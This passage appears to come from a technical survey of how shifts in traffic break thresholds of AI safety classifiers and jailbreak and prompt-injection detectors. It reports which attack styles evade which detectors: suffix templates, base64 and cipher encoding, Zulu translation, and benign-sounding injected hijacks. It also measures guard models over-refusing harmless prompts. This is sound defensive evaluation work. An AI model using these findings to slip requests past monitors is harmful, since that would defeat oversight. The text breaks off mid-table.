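The classifier and its threshold are the same, but the FPR has doubled because there are now three times as many security questions. On a million harmless exchanges a day, reviewers would get about 2,000 false flags instead of 1,000. Individual users would notice no difference, because a security question still has a 2.55% chance of a false flag and a recipe still has a 0.05% chance.

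The developer can raise the threshold to bring the FPR back to 0.1%, but the classifier will then catch fewer harmful inputs. If the scores of ordinary, hard and harmful inputs are each normally distributed with the same spread, and the classifier caught 80% of harmful inputs at the old threshold, it would catch about 72% at the new one.

The rates within groups can change too. Users might start asking more alarming questions about the same subject, or a product might launch in a language that was missing from the control sample. A shift in benign traffic can also lower the FPR. If the hard inputs in the example disappeared, the FPR would fall to 0.05%, and the classifier would miss misuse that it could catch at a lower threshold.

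### Why the highest scores matter most

A change in harmless traffic affects the FPR only if it changes the share of harmless inputs that score above the threshold. Suppose ten out of 10,000 harmless inputs score above a threshold of 0.99. If the scores of half the inputs rise from about 0.1 to about 0.4, the average score goes up by 0.15 and the FPR stays at 0.1%. If instead the scores of just ten inputs rise from 0.5 to 0.995, the average goes up by only 0.0005 and the FPR doubles. A developer who monitors the average score would investigate the first change and miss the second.

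The same shift in harmless scores changes the false-positive rate by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. The next table assumes that harmless scores are normally distributed and that the threshold gave the target rate before the shift.

| Target FPR | FPR if the mean rises by half a standard deviation | FPR if the spread grows by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 8.5% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 2.6% |
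| 0.1% | 0.48% | 0.50% |
| 0.01% | 0.064% | 0.097% |

A small increase in the spread of benign scores, with no change in their mean, multiplies a 5% false-positive rate by 1.7 and a 0.01% rate by almost ten.

It is hard to predict from the text alone whether a shift will change the false-positive rate (FPR). *ConformalGuard* set thresholds for a 1% FPR on one of two collections of legitimate email, Enron and SpamAssassin, and tested them on the other. The two collections are clearly different, since a separate classifier could identify the source of an email with 97.7% accuracy. Yet Claude's FPR stayed close to the target in both directions, at 0.6% and 0.8%. When thresholds were set on Enron, the small language model BERT flagged 2.1% of SpamAssassin emails and GPT-4o flagged none. GPT-4o flagged 1.7% of Enron emails when its threshold was set on SpamAssassin.

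The 2.1% is only about 17 of 801 emails, so the exact figure is uncertain. But the pattern suggests that SpamAssassin had more high-scoring emails for BERT and Enron had more for GPT-4o, so which inputs are hard depends on the classifier as well as the text.

### Test sets of hard benign inputs

XSTest and OR-Bench are collections of harmless prompts that look harmful. One XSTest prompt asks about Harry Potter's criminal history. Researchers use these benchmarks to test classifiers and to measure *over-refusal*, the tendency of safety-trained models to turn down harmless requests. A classifier's false-positive rate on either benchmark is the rate for one group in the formula above. To get the rate on real traffic, the tester also needs that group's share of the traffic and the false-positive rate on the rest.

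In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, by Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), guard models blocked hard harmless prompts much more often than ordinary ones. The team tested the models on 100 harmful requests, 100 hard prompts from OR-Bench, and 100 OR-Bench prompts that they treat as ordinary traffic. They report how many more harmful prompts than harmless ones each guard blocked. By subtraction, WildGuard blocked 78% of the hard prompts and 13% of the ordinary ones, while Llama Guard 3 blocked 10% and 1%. The team claims only the direction of such differences, not the exact rates.

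If these rates applied to traffic with 2% hard prompts, WildGuard would have an overall FPR of 14.3% and Llama Guard 3 would have 1.2%. About 89% of WildGuard's false alarms would come from ordinary prompts. Its 78% FPR on hard prompts would contribute only 1.6 of the 14.3 percentage points.

The choice of prompts within a benchmark also affects the FPR. In *HE-Guardrail*, Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.2% of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, far below the 10% of hard prompts it blocked in the other study. It also flagged 1.37% of AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, so the supposedly difficult OR-Bench prompts raised the FPR only slightly. Zhang, Guan and colleagues describe their hard set as adversarially selected, meaning that the prompts were chosen because they tend to cause false alarms. Real people who ask about poisons or burglary probably write easier prompts on average.

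These test sets are still useful for finding which users a classifier often wrongly flags and for comparing two classifiers on the same hard prompts. The overall FPR is a weighted average, so it can be low even when the rate for a small group is very high.

### Harmless questions in different words

Even rewording a harmless question can change its score. Punjabi tested this in the 2026 workshop paper *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, using 150 harmless prompts from XSTest and the hard part of OR-Bench. The five classifiers were Granite Guardian, WildGuard, ShieldGemma, Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation service. At their default thresholds, they flagged between 5% and 92% of harmless paraphrases, depending on the classifier. If such prompts made up 2% of traffic, they would add between 0.1 and 1.8 percentage points to the overall FPR.

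Punjabi proposes giving each prompt its own threshold, based on its paraphrases. This is the order-statistic rule with the paraphrases as the control sample, and it assumes that a harmless prompt and its paraphrases are exchangeable. For example, flagging a prompt only if it scores higher than all nine of its paraphrases gives an FPR of at most 10%. A target of 1% would require scoring 99 paraphrases of every prompt.

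This method reduced false positives on the harmless prompts to between 11% and 23%, but it also greatly reduced detection. At their default thresholds, the five classifiers had caught between 36% and 100% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench. At the new thresholds, Llama Guard 4 caught 42%, while the other four caught only 10–14%, about the same rate at which they flagged harmless prompts. Punjabi describes detection of 10–14% as close to the method's structural floor.

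The loss makes sense if the threshold for a harmful request comes from paraphrases of that request, because the paraphrases are harmful too. If a good classifier scores the original and all its paraphrases at 0.99, the original does not stand out, so the method lets it through. In effect, the method tests whether the original wording scores unusually high compared with other wordings of the same request. This might help against a jailbreak that depends on exact wording, but it is a poor test for a plainly worded harmful request.

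Punjabi interprets Llama Guard 4's better result as a sign that the model has learned to treat paraphrases alike. This interpretation needs separate evidence, because a classifier that scored all paraphrases identically would never rank the original highest.

Harmless prompts and their paraphrases also may not be exchangeable in practice. If they were, and no scores were tied, all ranks would be equally likely. Punjabi found that the ranks clearly departed from this for all five classifiers. The maximum gap between the observed and expected cumulative distributions ranged from 0.13 to 0.28. One possible reason is that benchmark authors choose prompts for their alarming wording, and paraphrasing often removes some of it.

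### A low rate on hard prompts and a high rate on real chats

A classifier can raise few false alarms on hard benign prompts but too many on ordinary traffic, as the detector MTK does. MTK compares a prompt's activations at each layer of a language model with those of stored reference prompts, some harmless and some malicious.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares MTK, a detector built by the same team, with seven others. The team set each detector's threshold for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then replaced the harmless test prompts with ones from OR-Bench.

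| Detector | FPR on Dolly | FPR on OR-Bench | TPR on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend | 4% | 55% | 99% |
| HSF | 5% | 32% | 38% |
| GradCuff | 5% | 12% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 4% | 9% | 71% |
| HiddenDetect | 5% | 6% | 83% |
| SmoothLLM | 6% | 4% | 95% |
| SaP | 4% | 3% | 73% |
| MTK | 5% | 2% | 95% |

The same change in harmless inputs raised the FPR for some detectors and lowered it for others. MTK had the lowest rate, at 2%, but a quarter of its harmless reference prompts were hard benign prompts, which in the released version come from OR-Bench. We therefore can't infer from this rate how MTK would handle other kinds of hard prompts.

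Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also added OR-Bench prompts to the other detectors' training data. SelfDefend's FPR on OR-Bench fell from 55% to 26% with no loss of detection, while SaP's fell from 3% to 1% but its TPR dropped from 73% to 41%. They conclude that MTK's advantage comes mainly from its method rather than its data. This is plausible for most of the other detectors, whose false alarms fell only modestly, but SelfDefend's result shows that training data can matter a lot.

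Tehabsim and colleagues then tested MTK on real conversations. They ran it with four language models: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also tested three other detectors that use a model's internals:

- GradSafe compares the gradients that a prompt produces with those of known unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect measures how closely a prompt's activations match a direction associated with refusal.
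- A linear probe learns to separate MTK's harmless and malicious reference prompts.

A fifth detector, windowed perplexity, looks only at the text and flags prompts with improbable stretches of words. As in the original tests, the team set thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 Dolly prompts. These thresholds worked on fresh Dolly prompts. On Llama-2, MTK's FPR stayed close to 5%, and it caught 92.9% of one type of jailbreak, compared with the 95% its developers reported.

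The table shows the share of harmless user prompts that the detectors flagged at the Dolly thresholds. The 500 prompts come from ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot messages.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
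| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK flagged 2.3 to 5.4 times the intended share of harmless chats. Of the 20 combinations, 19 exceeded the 5% target, and 16 exceeded about 9%, the most that chance could plausibly produce in such a small control sample. On WildChat, 19 of 20 again exceeded the target.

The control sample had only 200 prompts, so Tehabsim and colleagues checked whether its size caused the problem. They set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat and still got lower FPRs than with Dolly. They also removed WildChat prompts that contained obvious signs of a jailbreak, which made little difference. So the problem came mostly from the kind of prompts in the control sample.

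Dolly was an especially poor choice for MTK and the linear probe because 300 of their 800 harmless reference prompts also came from Dolly. The team had excluded exact overlaps, but new Dolly prompts still resembled the references and scored lower than real chats. This resemblance cannot be the only reason too many chats were flagged, because GradSafe and perplexity also flagged too many and don't use those references.

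Thresholds set on either ToxicChat or WildChat worked better on the other dataset than thresholds set on Dolly did, though neither transferred exactly. Both datasets only approximate a particular product's traffic. WildChat's labels for harmless prompts were also assigned automatically, so some prompts counted as false alarms may actually be misuse.

MTK's developers say they set the threshold for their main evaluation on part of ToxicChat. The released code does not include that procedure, so Tehabsim and colleagues could not reproduce it exactly.

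### Detection figures at a threshold that is too low

Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds to flag 5% of harmless ToxicChat prompts and measured detection again. These are the average true-positive rates for Llama-2 over twelve attack families.

| Detector | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | TPR, Dolly threshold | TPR, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
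| Linear probe | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

The detectors did not get worse between the two columns of TPRs. Their scores were the same and only the thresholds changed.

Someone who used only Dolly could accurately report a TPR of about 95% at an FPR of 5%. But a developer whose users write like those in ToxicChat could not get both rates at once. Keeping the same threshold would flag a fifth of harmless prompts, and changing it to lower the FPR to 5% would miss 30% of attacks instead of 5%.

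Setting thresholds on easy prompts inflates some detectors' TPRs more than others. MTK leads GradSafe by 19 points at the Dolly thresholds, but GradSafe leads by 13 points when both thresholds come from real chats. MTK led only because it was also flagging three times as many harmless chats. On Vicuna, the linear probe and HiddenDetect have similar TPRs at the Dolly thresholds, 76.5% and 77.2%, but resetting the thresholds on real chats lowers them to 40.3% and 52.9%.

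When benign traffic shifts, the old threshold can also flag too few prompts. HiddenDetect on Mistral flagged only 2.6% of ToxicChat prompts at the Dolly threshold, and resetting the threshold raised the true-positive rate from 3.7% to 9.4%.

These comparisons show that the choice of harmless data can reverse the ranking of two detectors even when the detectors stay the same. The figures are not a fair ranking of all four methods. Tehabsim and colleagues warn that they had to adapt GradSafe for every model except Llama-2, and that their HiddenDetect is also an adaptation.

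### Attacks that disappear at the correct threshold

The averages over twelve families hide some near-total failures. One family, SAA, puts a harmful request into a fixed template and adds a suffix designed to make the model comply. On Llama-3, MTK's AUROC for SAA was 0.918, but at the ToxicChat threshold MTK caught one of the 500 SAA prompts, a TPR of 0.002. If the scores for harmful and harmless prompts were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.918 would give a TPR of about 63% at a 5% FPR.

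Such a gap can arise when an attack produces prompts with nearly identical scores. Suppose every SAA prompt scores higher than 92% of harmless chats and lower than the other 8%. The AUROC is then 0.92. But a threshold that flags the top 5% of harmless chats is above every SAA prompt's score, so the TPR is zero. Lowering the threshold to flag slightly more than 8% of harmless chats raises the TPR to 100%.

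On Llama-2, MTK's detection of SAA jumps in this way just above an FPR of 5%. At the Dolly threshold, which gives an FPR of 23.6% on the same chats, MTK would catch all the SAA prompts, so a developer who tested only at that threshold would see no weakness. The Llama-2 result could change greatly with another control sample, whereas the TPR on Llama-3 stays low when the threshold moves a little.

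The released SAA prompts all contain the same request, so the failure might have been specific to that request. To check, Tehabsim and colleagues combined the template and suffixes with 850 different harmful requests. MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama-2, 0.7% on Llama-3 and 1.8% on Vicuna. Without the suffix, it caught 93.5%, 96.9% and 6.7%, respectively, so the suffix hid the attack on the two Llama models. The team reused the published suffixes without optimising them for the new requests, so these prompts may not be effective jailbreaks.

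Detectors also missed attacks other than SAA. Excluding perplexity, 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model had at least one sizeable attack family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a TPR below 20%. Nine still did when SAA was excluded, and eight of those nine missed harmful requests translated into Zulu. Some other misses instead happened because the detector ranked the attack badly to begin with, which matters when deciding how to fix them.

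Detection was much lower at a target of 1%. The next table gives averages over the twelve families for Llama-3.

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 5% target | TPR at 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.947 | 64.6% | 20.0% |
| Linear probe | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Windowed perplexity | 0.595 | 23.3% | 16.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.591 | 8.5% | 1.2% |

The probe's 41.6% was the highest average detection rate at the 1% FPR target for any internal detector on any of the four models. MTK has the best AUROC in the table but catches barely more than perplexity, whose AUROC is only slightly better than chance. Perplexity does well at strict thresholds because SAA's suffixes are very unusual text. At the 1% target, it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, but it caught almost no fluent attacks. Adding an internal detector could catch the fluent attacks,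 provided the developer sets the thresholds for the combined FPR.

The results at a 1% FPR are less precise than those at 5%, because 1% of the 500 harmless test chats is only five false alarms. The measured rates ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%. The probe on Llama-3 reached its 41.6% with a measured FPR of 0.4%, so its lead is not explained by a threshold that allowed too many false alarms.

All the attacks were published, and none of the attackers tried to avoid these detectors, so a determined attacker would probably do better. However, the TPR counts attack prompts whether or not they work. When Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 answers that an automated judge had called harmful, only three contained harm that someone could act on. A low TPR therefore means many attack prompts get through, but it does not measure how much harm follows.

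### Changing the reference prompts

A developer who sees too many false alarms on real chats may want to add real chats to both the control sample and the detector's reference data. For detectors like MTK, adding them to the reference data changes the scores, including those of attacks.

MTK sorts its 1,600 reference prompts by how close their activations are to those of the prompt under test. It does this at every layer and takes the average rank of the k nearest harmless references:

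r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_k)/k

Here m_j is the number of malicious references closer than the j-th nearest harmless one. With k = 10, the smallest possible value is 5.5, which occurs when the ten nearest references are all harmless. MTK then flags prompts whose pattern of ranks across the layers differs from that of harmless reference prompts.

MTK therefore detects unusual prompts, which are not always malicious. On three of the four models, SAA prompts had fewer malicious references nearby than harmless prompts did. MTK's sensitivity to unusual prompts could also help explain the false alarms on ToxicChat, since real users write many things that do not resemble the reference prompts.

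Tehabsim and colleagues tested how much the choice of references matters by replacing 200 of the 800 malicious ones, either with ordinary malicious prompts from the same source or with prompts in the style of SAA. Each time, they reset the threshold to give a 5% FPR on real chats. The table gives TPRs averaged over three sets of references.

| Model | SAA: original | SAA: ordinary replacements | SAA: SAA-style replacements | Other families: original | Other families: ordinary replacements | Other families: SAA-style replacements |
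|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the SAA-style references solved the SAA problem completely but lowered detection of other attacks by about six or seven points. On Mistral, they reduced detection of SAA and almost eliminated detection of the other families. The target FPR was 5% in every case, so it would not show these differences.

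Randomly changing the reference prompts can have a large effect on detection. When Tehabsim and colleagues drew new reference prompts from the same sources and kept everything else fixed, MTK's detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. The overall AUROC stayed fairly stable, so it barely reflected these swings. The swings were not always larger than the uncertainty from the sample of attack prompts, and the researchers do not claim that references are always the main source of variation.

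Tehabsim and colleagues also repeated the full evaluation with 50 random seeds, each of which changes the references, the sample of attacks and the final anomaly detector. The seeds in MTK's released configuration gave the highest average AUROC of all the runs for three models and the second highest for Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how MTK's developers chose those seeds, but a result from one of them probably overstates what a developer would get with a different seed.

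Small errors in the reference data can matter too. Three badly formatted entries in the malicious references for Llama-2 were often among the nearest neighbours of SAA prompts. Across 50 draws, the AUROC for SAA tended to be higher when the references contained more of these entries (a rank correlation of 0.83). Replacing them with normal malicious prompts lowered the AUROC. Part of MTK's apparent ability to recognise SAA on Llama-2 therefore came from formatting errors and would be lost if someone cleaned up the data.

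## Telling a worse ranking from a misplaced threshold

Resetting a threshold on new harmless traffic returns the false-positive rate to its target, but it may not restore the detection rate. No threshold will help much if harmful inputs no longer rank above harmless ones, but if they still do, the old threshold may just be in the wrong place. The scores may also no longer be accurate as probabilities, which matters only to someone who uses them that way.

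The table below shows how different causes can look alike. It uses the invented classifier from the discussion of sampling error. Before the shift, the classifier's scores have a mean of 0 for harmless inputs and 2.5 for harmful ones, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the old threshold of 2.326 gives an FPR of 1%. The oracle threshold is the one that gives an FPR of 1% on the new harmless inputs.

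| Change in scores | AUROC | FPR, old threshold | TPR, old threshold | TPR, oracle threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 1% | 57% | 57% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.96 | 0.04% | 20% | 57% |
| Only harmful scores fall by 1 | 0.86 | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| Only harmless scores rise by 1 | 0.86 | 9.2% | 57% | 20% |

When all scores fall, detection drops to 20%, and a new threshold fully restores it. When only the scores of harmful inputs fall, detection also drops to 20%, but the threshold already gives a 1% FPR. When the scores of harmless inputs rise, detection seems unaffected only because the classifier now flags 9% of harmless inputs.

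### A measurement for each failure

AUROC on the new data measures the ranking as a whole, and the TPR at an oracle threshold measures it at the target false-positive rate. Comparing that TPR with the TPR at the frozen threshold splits the fall in detection into two parts:

fall in TPR = (TPR before − TPR oracle) + (TPR oracle − TPR frozen)

The first bracket is the loss from worse ranking at the target rate, and the second is the loss that a new threshold would recover. The second is negative if the frozen threshold is too low, as happened when Tehabsim and colleagues moved thresholds from curated prompts to real chats. Calculating either bracket requires labelled harmful inputs from after the shift. Checking the FPR at the frozen threshold requires only harmless ones, so it is the easier test to run first.

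To check whether scores still behave as probabilities, a tester can use the expected calibration error (ECE) and the *calibration slope*. The slope is b in a logistic regression of the true labels on the scores:

log-odds of harm = a + b × log-odds of the score

Ideally a is 0 and b is 1. A slope b below 1 means the scores are too extreme. For example, if b is 0.5 and a is 0, a score of 0.98 corresponds to a probability of only about 0.88. A slope near zero means the scores carry almost no information, and a negative slope means content with higher scores is less likely to be harmful.

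A low ECE can be misleading when attacks are rare in the test set. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 had an ECE of 6.2%, but a detector that gave every input a score of zero would have an ECE of only 7.2%, the share of inputs that are attacks. On the attacks alone, Prompt Guard's scores were on average 0.91 below the correct value of 1.

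ECE can improve greatly without the detector catching any more attacks. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) applied temperature scaling to the same detector on a test set that was 88% attacks. The ECE fell from 82% to 57%, but at a threshold of 0.5 the detector missed 39,119 of 41,981 attacks both before and after.

Even a well-calibrated classifier can give the same score to inputs that need different decisions. Suppose that among inputs with a score of 0.6, half have a 90% chance of being harmful and half have a 30% chance. The score is correct on average, but a developer who wants to flag everything with more than a 50% chance of being harmful has to flag both halves, because no threshold can separate them. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) calls this problem *grouping loss* and derives a formula for the loss in decision quality that remains after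 recalibration. Reducing grouping loss requires a classifier that gives the two halves different scores.

### One classifier under several shifts

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports all three kinds of measurement for one classifier. The classifier adds three learned vectors to the system prompt of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and records how much the model attends to them at the end of the prompt. Decision trees then turn these attention values into a score. The researchers trained the classifier on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a publicly available safety dataset.

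They then tested it on other BeaverTails prompts, on paraphrases and translations of them, and on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak-style prompts. Every shift applied to both harmless and harmful prompts. For the last column, they moved the threshold using a labelled part of the new data.

| Test prompts | AUROC | ECE | Slope | F1, old threshold | F1, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
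| BeaverTails | 0.985 | 4.5% | 0.54 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.850 | 36.6% | 0.51 | 0.559 | 0.664 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 20.3% | 0.32 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| English round trip | 0.987 | 4.1% | 0.76 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Chinese | 0.802 | 24.7% | 0.43 | 0.731 | 0.719 |
| French | 0.778 | 23.2% | 0.42 | 0.688 | 0.749 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that thresholds fail before rankings because F1 fell by more than AUROC. That comparison is weak because the two measures have different scales. When AUROC falls from 0.985 to 0.850, the share of harmful–harmless pairs in the wrong order rises from 1.5% to 15%, so the ranking is much worse. On WildJailbreak, the new threshold also recovered less than a third of the lost F1.

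Much of the remaining loss came from the mix of harmful and benign prompts. F1 depends on prevalence, and about 78% of the BeaverTails test prompts were harmful. When the team weighted each dataset to be half harmful, the best threshold for BeaverTails gave an F1 of 0.790 on WildJailbreak, compared with 0.796 at the oracle threshold, so it was almost exactly right. Another score in the study had a serious threshold problem. Its F1 was 0.420 at the old threshold and 0.725 at the oracle threshold, though its AUROC of 0.784 was not far below the main classifier's 0.850.

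The team also fitted a calibration map on BeaverTails and applied it to the other datasets. On WildJailbreak, this raised F1 from 0.559 to 0.667 without WildJailbreak labels, close to the oracle's 0.678. The map could do this because, unlike temperature scaling, it has an intercept, so a mapped score of 0.5 corresponds to a different raw score, which in effect moves the threshold. But on the English round-trip prompts, where the raw scores were already fine, the same map raised the ECE from 4.1% to 17.1%.

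Luo and colleagues also set a threshold using only harmless prompts, choosing one that flagged 1% of 500 BeaverTails prompts. The FPR was 1.2% on other BeaverTails prompts but 0.2% on WildJailbreak, where the classifier caught 3% of harmful prompts, compared with 25% at an oracle threshold. The FPR was lower on WildJailbreak because fewer of its harmless prompts had high scores. An unlucky sample of 500 can't explain the low rate, because the same threshold gave close to the intended 1% on other BeaverTails prompts.

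This shift therefore made the threshold too strict. Resetting it would raise detection eightfold, to 25% at a 1% FPR, but the classifier would still miss three-quarters of harmful prompts, so its ranking also needs to improve.

A high AUROC before a shift did not predict a high AUROC after it. Logistic regression and another linear method, used in place of the decision trees, still had an AUROC of about 0.98 on BeaverTails, but they averaged 0.55 and 0.64 across the shifted datasets, compared with 0.75 for the trees. On all five language models tested, the original method had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in distribution but 0.60 to 0.85 on WildJailbreak.

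### Why both classes need the same change

Attackers sometimes encode a request to hide it from a filter, for example in base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. A natural test is to encode the harmful prompts and compare their scores with the scores of ordinary harmless prompts. On this test, the classifier of Luo and colleagues had an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.89, which suggests that it can recognize harmful content despite the encoding.

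The classifier could not tell harmful prompts from harmless ones when both were encoded. Its AUROC was 0.51 for base64 and 0.50 and 0.52 for two simple letter-substitution ciphers. It had done well when only the harmful prompts were encoded because it was telling encoded text from plain text. On that test, a measure of how varied the characters in a prompt are, which uses no language model, did even better, with an AUROC of at least 0.997. On the same prompts without encoding, the measure was at chance (0.513).

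A developer whose harmless users never send base64 might be happy to flag all of it. But that rule depends only on format, so it would wrongly flag harmless messages once programmers began pasting encoded files into the chat. Fomin's method of holding out whole datasets would not catch this mistake, because the clue comes from the encoding rather than the dataset.

Translating prompts can introduce artifacts that affect a classifier's scores. On prompts translated into Japanese, the AUROC was 0.228, so harmless prompts usually scored higher than harmful ones. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the translation program, whose Japanese output made different prompts unusually similar, and they do not treat the result as evidence about Japanese users.

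### When only the attacks change

In one case Biswas tested, two groups of attacks share the same 778 harmless documents. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of 399 harmless stand-alone prompts, then applied it unchanged to emails and tables with an injected instruction at the end. In the first group, of 60 attacks, the instruction inserted a scam or misinformation. In the second, of 150, it dictated the form of the answer, for example by demanding emoji or another language.

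| Detector | FPR on documents | TPR, scams and misinformation | TPR, hijacks | AUROC, scams and misinformation | AUROC, hijacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 39.7% | 35.0% | 30.7% | 0.444 | 0.424 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 14.5% | 78.3% | 30.7% | 0.894 | 0.625 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 2.7% | 10.0% | 3.3% | 0.694 | 0.585 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 0.1% | 53.3% | 19.5% | 0.929 | 0.909 |

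The larger Prompt Guard caught 78% of the scams and misinformation but only 31% of the hijacks. The FPR was the same in both cases because the harmless documents and the threshold were the same, so a developer who monitors only false alarms would not notice a shift from one kind of attack to the other.

The AUROC also fell, from 0.894 to 0.625, so the main problem was ranking. At an oracle threshold with a 1% FPR on these documents, the detector would catch 32% of the scams and misinformation and 4% of the hijacks. It caught more at its frozen threshold only because it flagged 14.5% of harmless documents. ProtectAI would catch less than 2% of either group at its own oracle threshold.

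Biswas says Prompt Guard fails because it reacts mostly to harmful wording, which the hijacks lack. ProtectAI gave harmless-sounding hijack instructions an average score of 0.52 on their own and 0.07 inside a document. Padding of the same length did not lower the score, so the drop seems to come from the ordinary text around the instruction, not the added length.

For the Qwen judge, Biswas blames only the threshold, since the AUROC on hijacks was still 0.909. The threshold was too strict, flagging about one document in 778 when a 1% FPR would allow about eight. But the AUROC does not establish that a new threshold would be enough. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.909 would give a TPR of only about 33% at a 1% FPR. Lan and colleagues found an even larger gap between AUROC and TPR with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Its AUROC was 0.897, the best of the four detectors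 they compared, but it caught only 8.4% of attacks at a 1% FPR. Biswas reports no TPR at an oracle threshold for the Qwen judge, so we can't tell how many of the missed hijacks were due to the threshold.

A shift in subject matter can change how many attacks a detector catches or how many harmless texts it flags. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector based on DistilBERT, a small language model, and tested it on attacks and harmless texts from four specialised fields at a threshold of 0.5. On computer code it caught only 44% of attacks and flagged 3% of harmless texts. On legal texts it caught 99% and flagged 25%, though the FPR varied widely across five training runs. Neither problem is visible in the overall F1 of 0.89. These rates alone do not show whether setting a different threshold for each field would fix both problems.

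Shire and Kim tested whether changing the threshold could fix false positives on harmless questions about topics such as security and system prompts, which they had collected from public datasets. Their best detector, based on DeBERTa, caught 98.4% of attacks at a 1% FPR on ordinary data, but at a threshold of 0.5 it flagged 31% of these questions. They varied the threshold in small steps and found no setting that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the questions. Many of the questions had scores close to 1, among the attacks, so the shift in harmless inputs had worsened the ranking itself.

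Retraining can repair a ranking, but perhaps only for inputs like those in the new training data. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless security-related prompts to the training data, written in the style of one part of their test set. The FPR fell from 48% to 0.1% on that part but stayed at 31% on the questions from public datasets.

For attacks that change gradually, *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) proposes continuous retraining. Its detector, trained on one month of human labels and then on its own labels over a ten-month collection of prompts, performed as well as one trained with real labels throughout. The danger is a new attack that scores near zero, like many of the hijacks in Biswas's tests, because the detector would label it harmless and then train on that wrong label. The paper therefore adds a separate monitor that looks for new jailbreaks by testing whether prompt templates make a model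 produce harmful output.

### What counts as a positive

A TPR also depends on which inputs the tester labels harmful. Biswas first used a full public set of injected instructions, and detectors gave many of them low scores. Some only asked the model to recommend a book or summarise a report, so a low score was arguably correct. Biswas removed these harmless instructions, which would otherwise have counted as misses when detectors let them through and lowered the measured TPR.

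It is harder to choose whether to count every attempted attack or only the successful ones. Luo and colleagues tested this with 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, each in plain form and inside one of five jailbreak templates. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the requests and used Llama Guard 3 to decide which answers were harmful. The templates raised the number of harmful answers from 5 to 27 and lowered the AUROC for harmful versus harmless requests from 0.936 to 0.803.

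Among the 100 requests in templates, the successful attacks tended to have lower scores than the failed ones. With successful attacks as the positive class, the AUROC was 0.22 (chance is 0.5). At a threshold with a nominal FPR of 5% on BeaverTails, the filter stopped 31 of the 73 failed attacks (42.5%) but only 4 of the 27 successful ones (14.8%). Prompts that resemble benign requests may both score lower and be more likely to get the model to comply, which would explain the pattern, but the experiment does not establish the cause.

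Resetting the threshold does not solve this. At a nominal FPR of 10%, the filter stopped 81% of failed attacks and 30% of successful ones. At 1%, the threshold was higher than every score in the experiment, so the filter stopped nothing. At 5%, the filter still stopped about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking that affected the same number of harmless users.

The 14.8% figure comes from only 27 successes, so its 95% interval runs from about 6% to 32%. The gap between failed and successful attacks is 28 points, with an interval from 9 to 45. The number of successes also depends on the judge. A second judge, Qwen3-14B, counted only 14 of the 27 answers as harmful, though the AUROC for success was still 0.22. The team discarded a third judge because it had marked about 30% of outright refusals as successful attacks.

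The pattern also doesn't hold everywhere. When Mistral answered the same requests, the AUROC for success was 0.49, no different from chance. In Biswas's tests, the attacks that detectors missed worked about as often as those they caught. On one target model, for example, 38% of the attacks that ProtectAI missed succeeded, compared with 46% of those it caught, a difference that chance could explain.

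If the aim is to prevent harmful answers, the tester should report the TPR on successful attacks separately. A developer looking for accounts that attempt misuse would want to count failed attempts too. Luo and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the same internal readings to predict whether an attack succeeded had an AUROC of 0.93. Success labels apply to one model and one judge, so a developer would need new ones for each model.

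### From symptom to remedy

| Symptom after the shift | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
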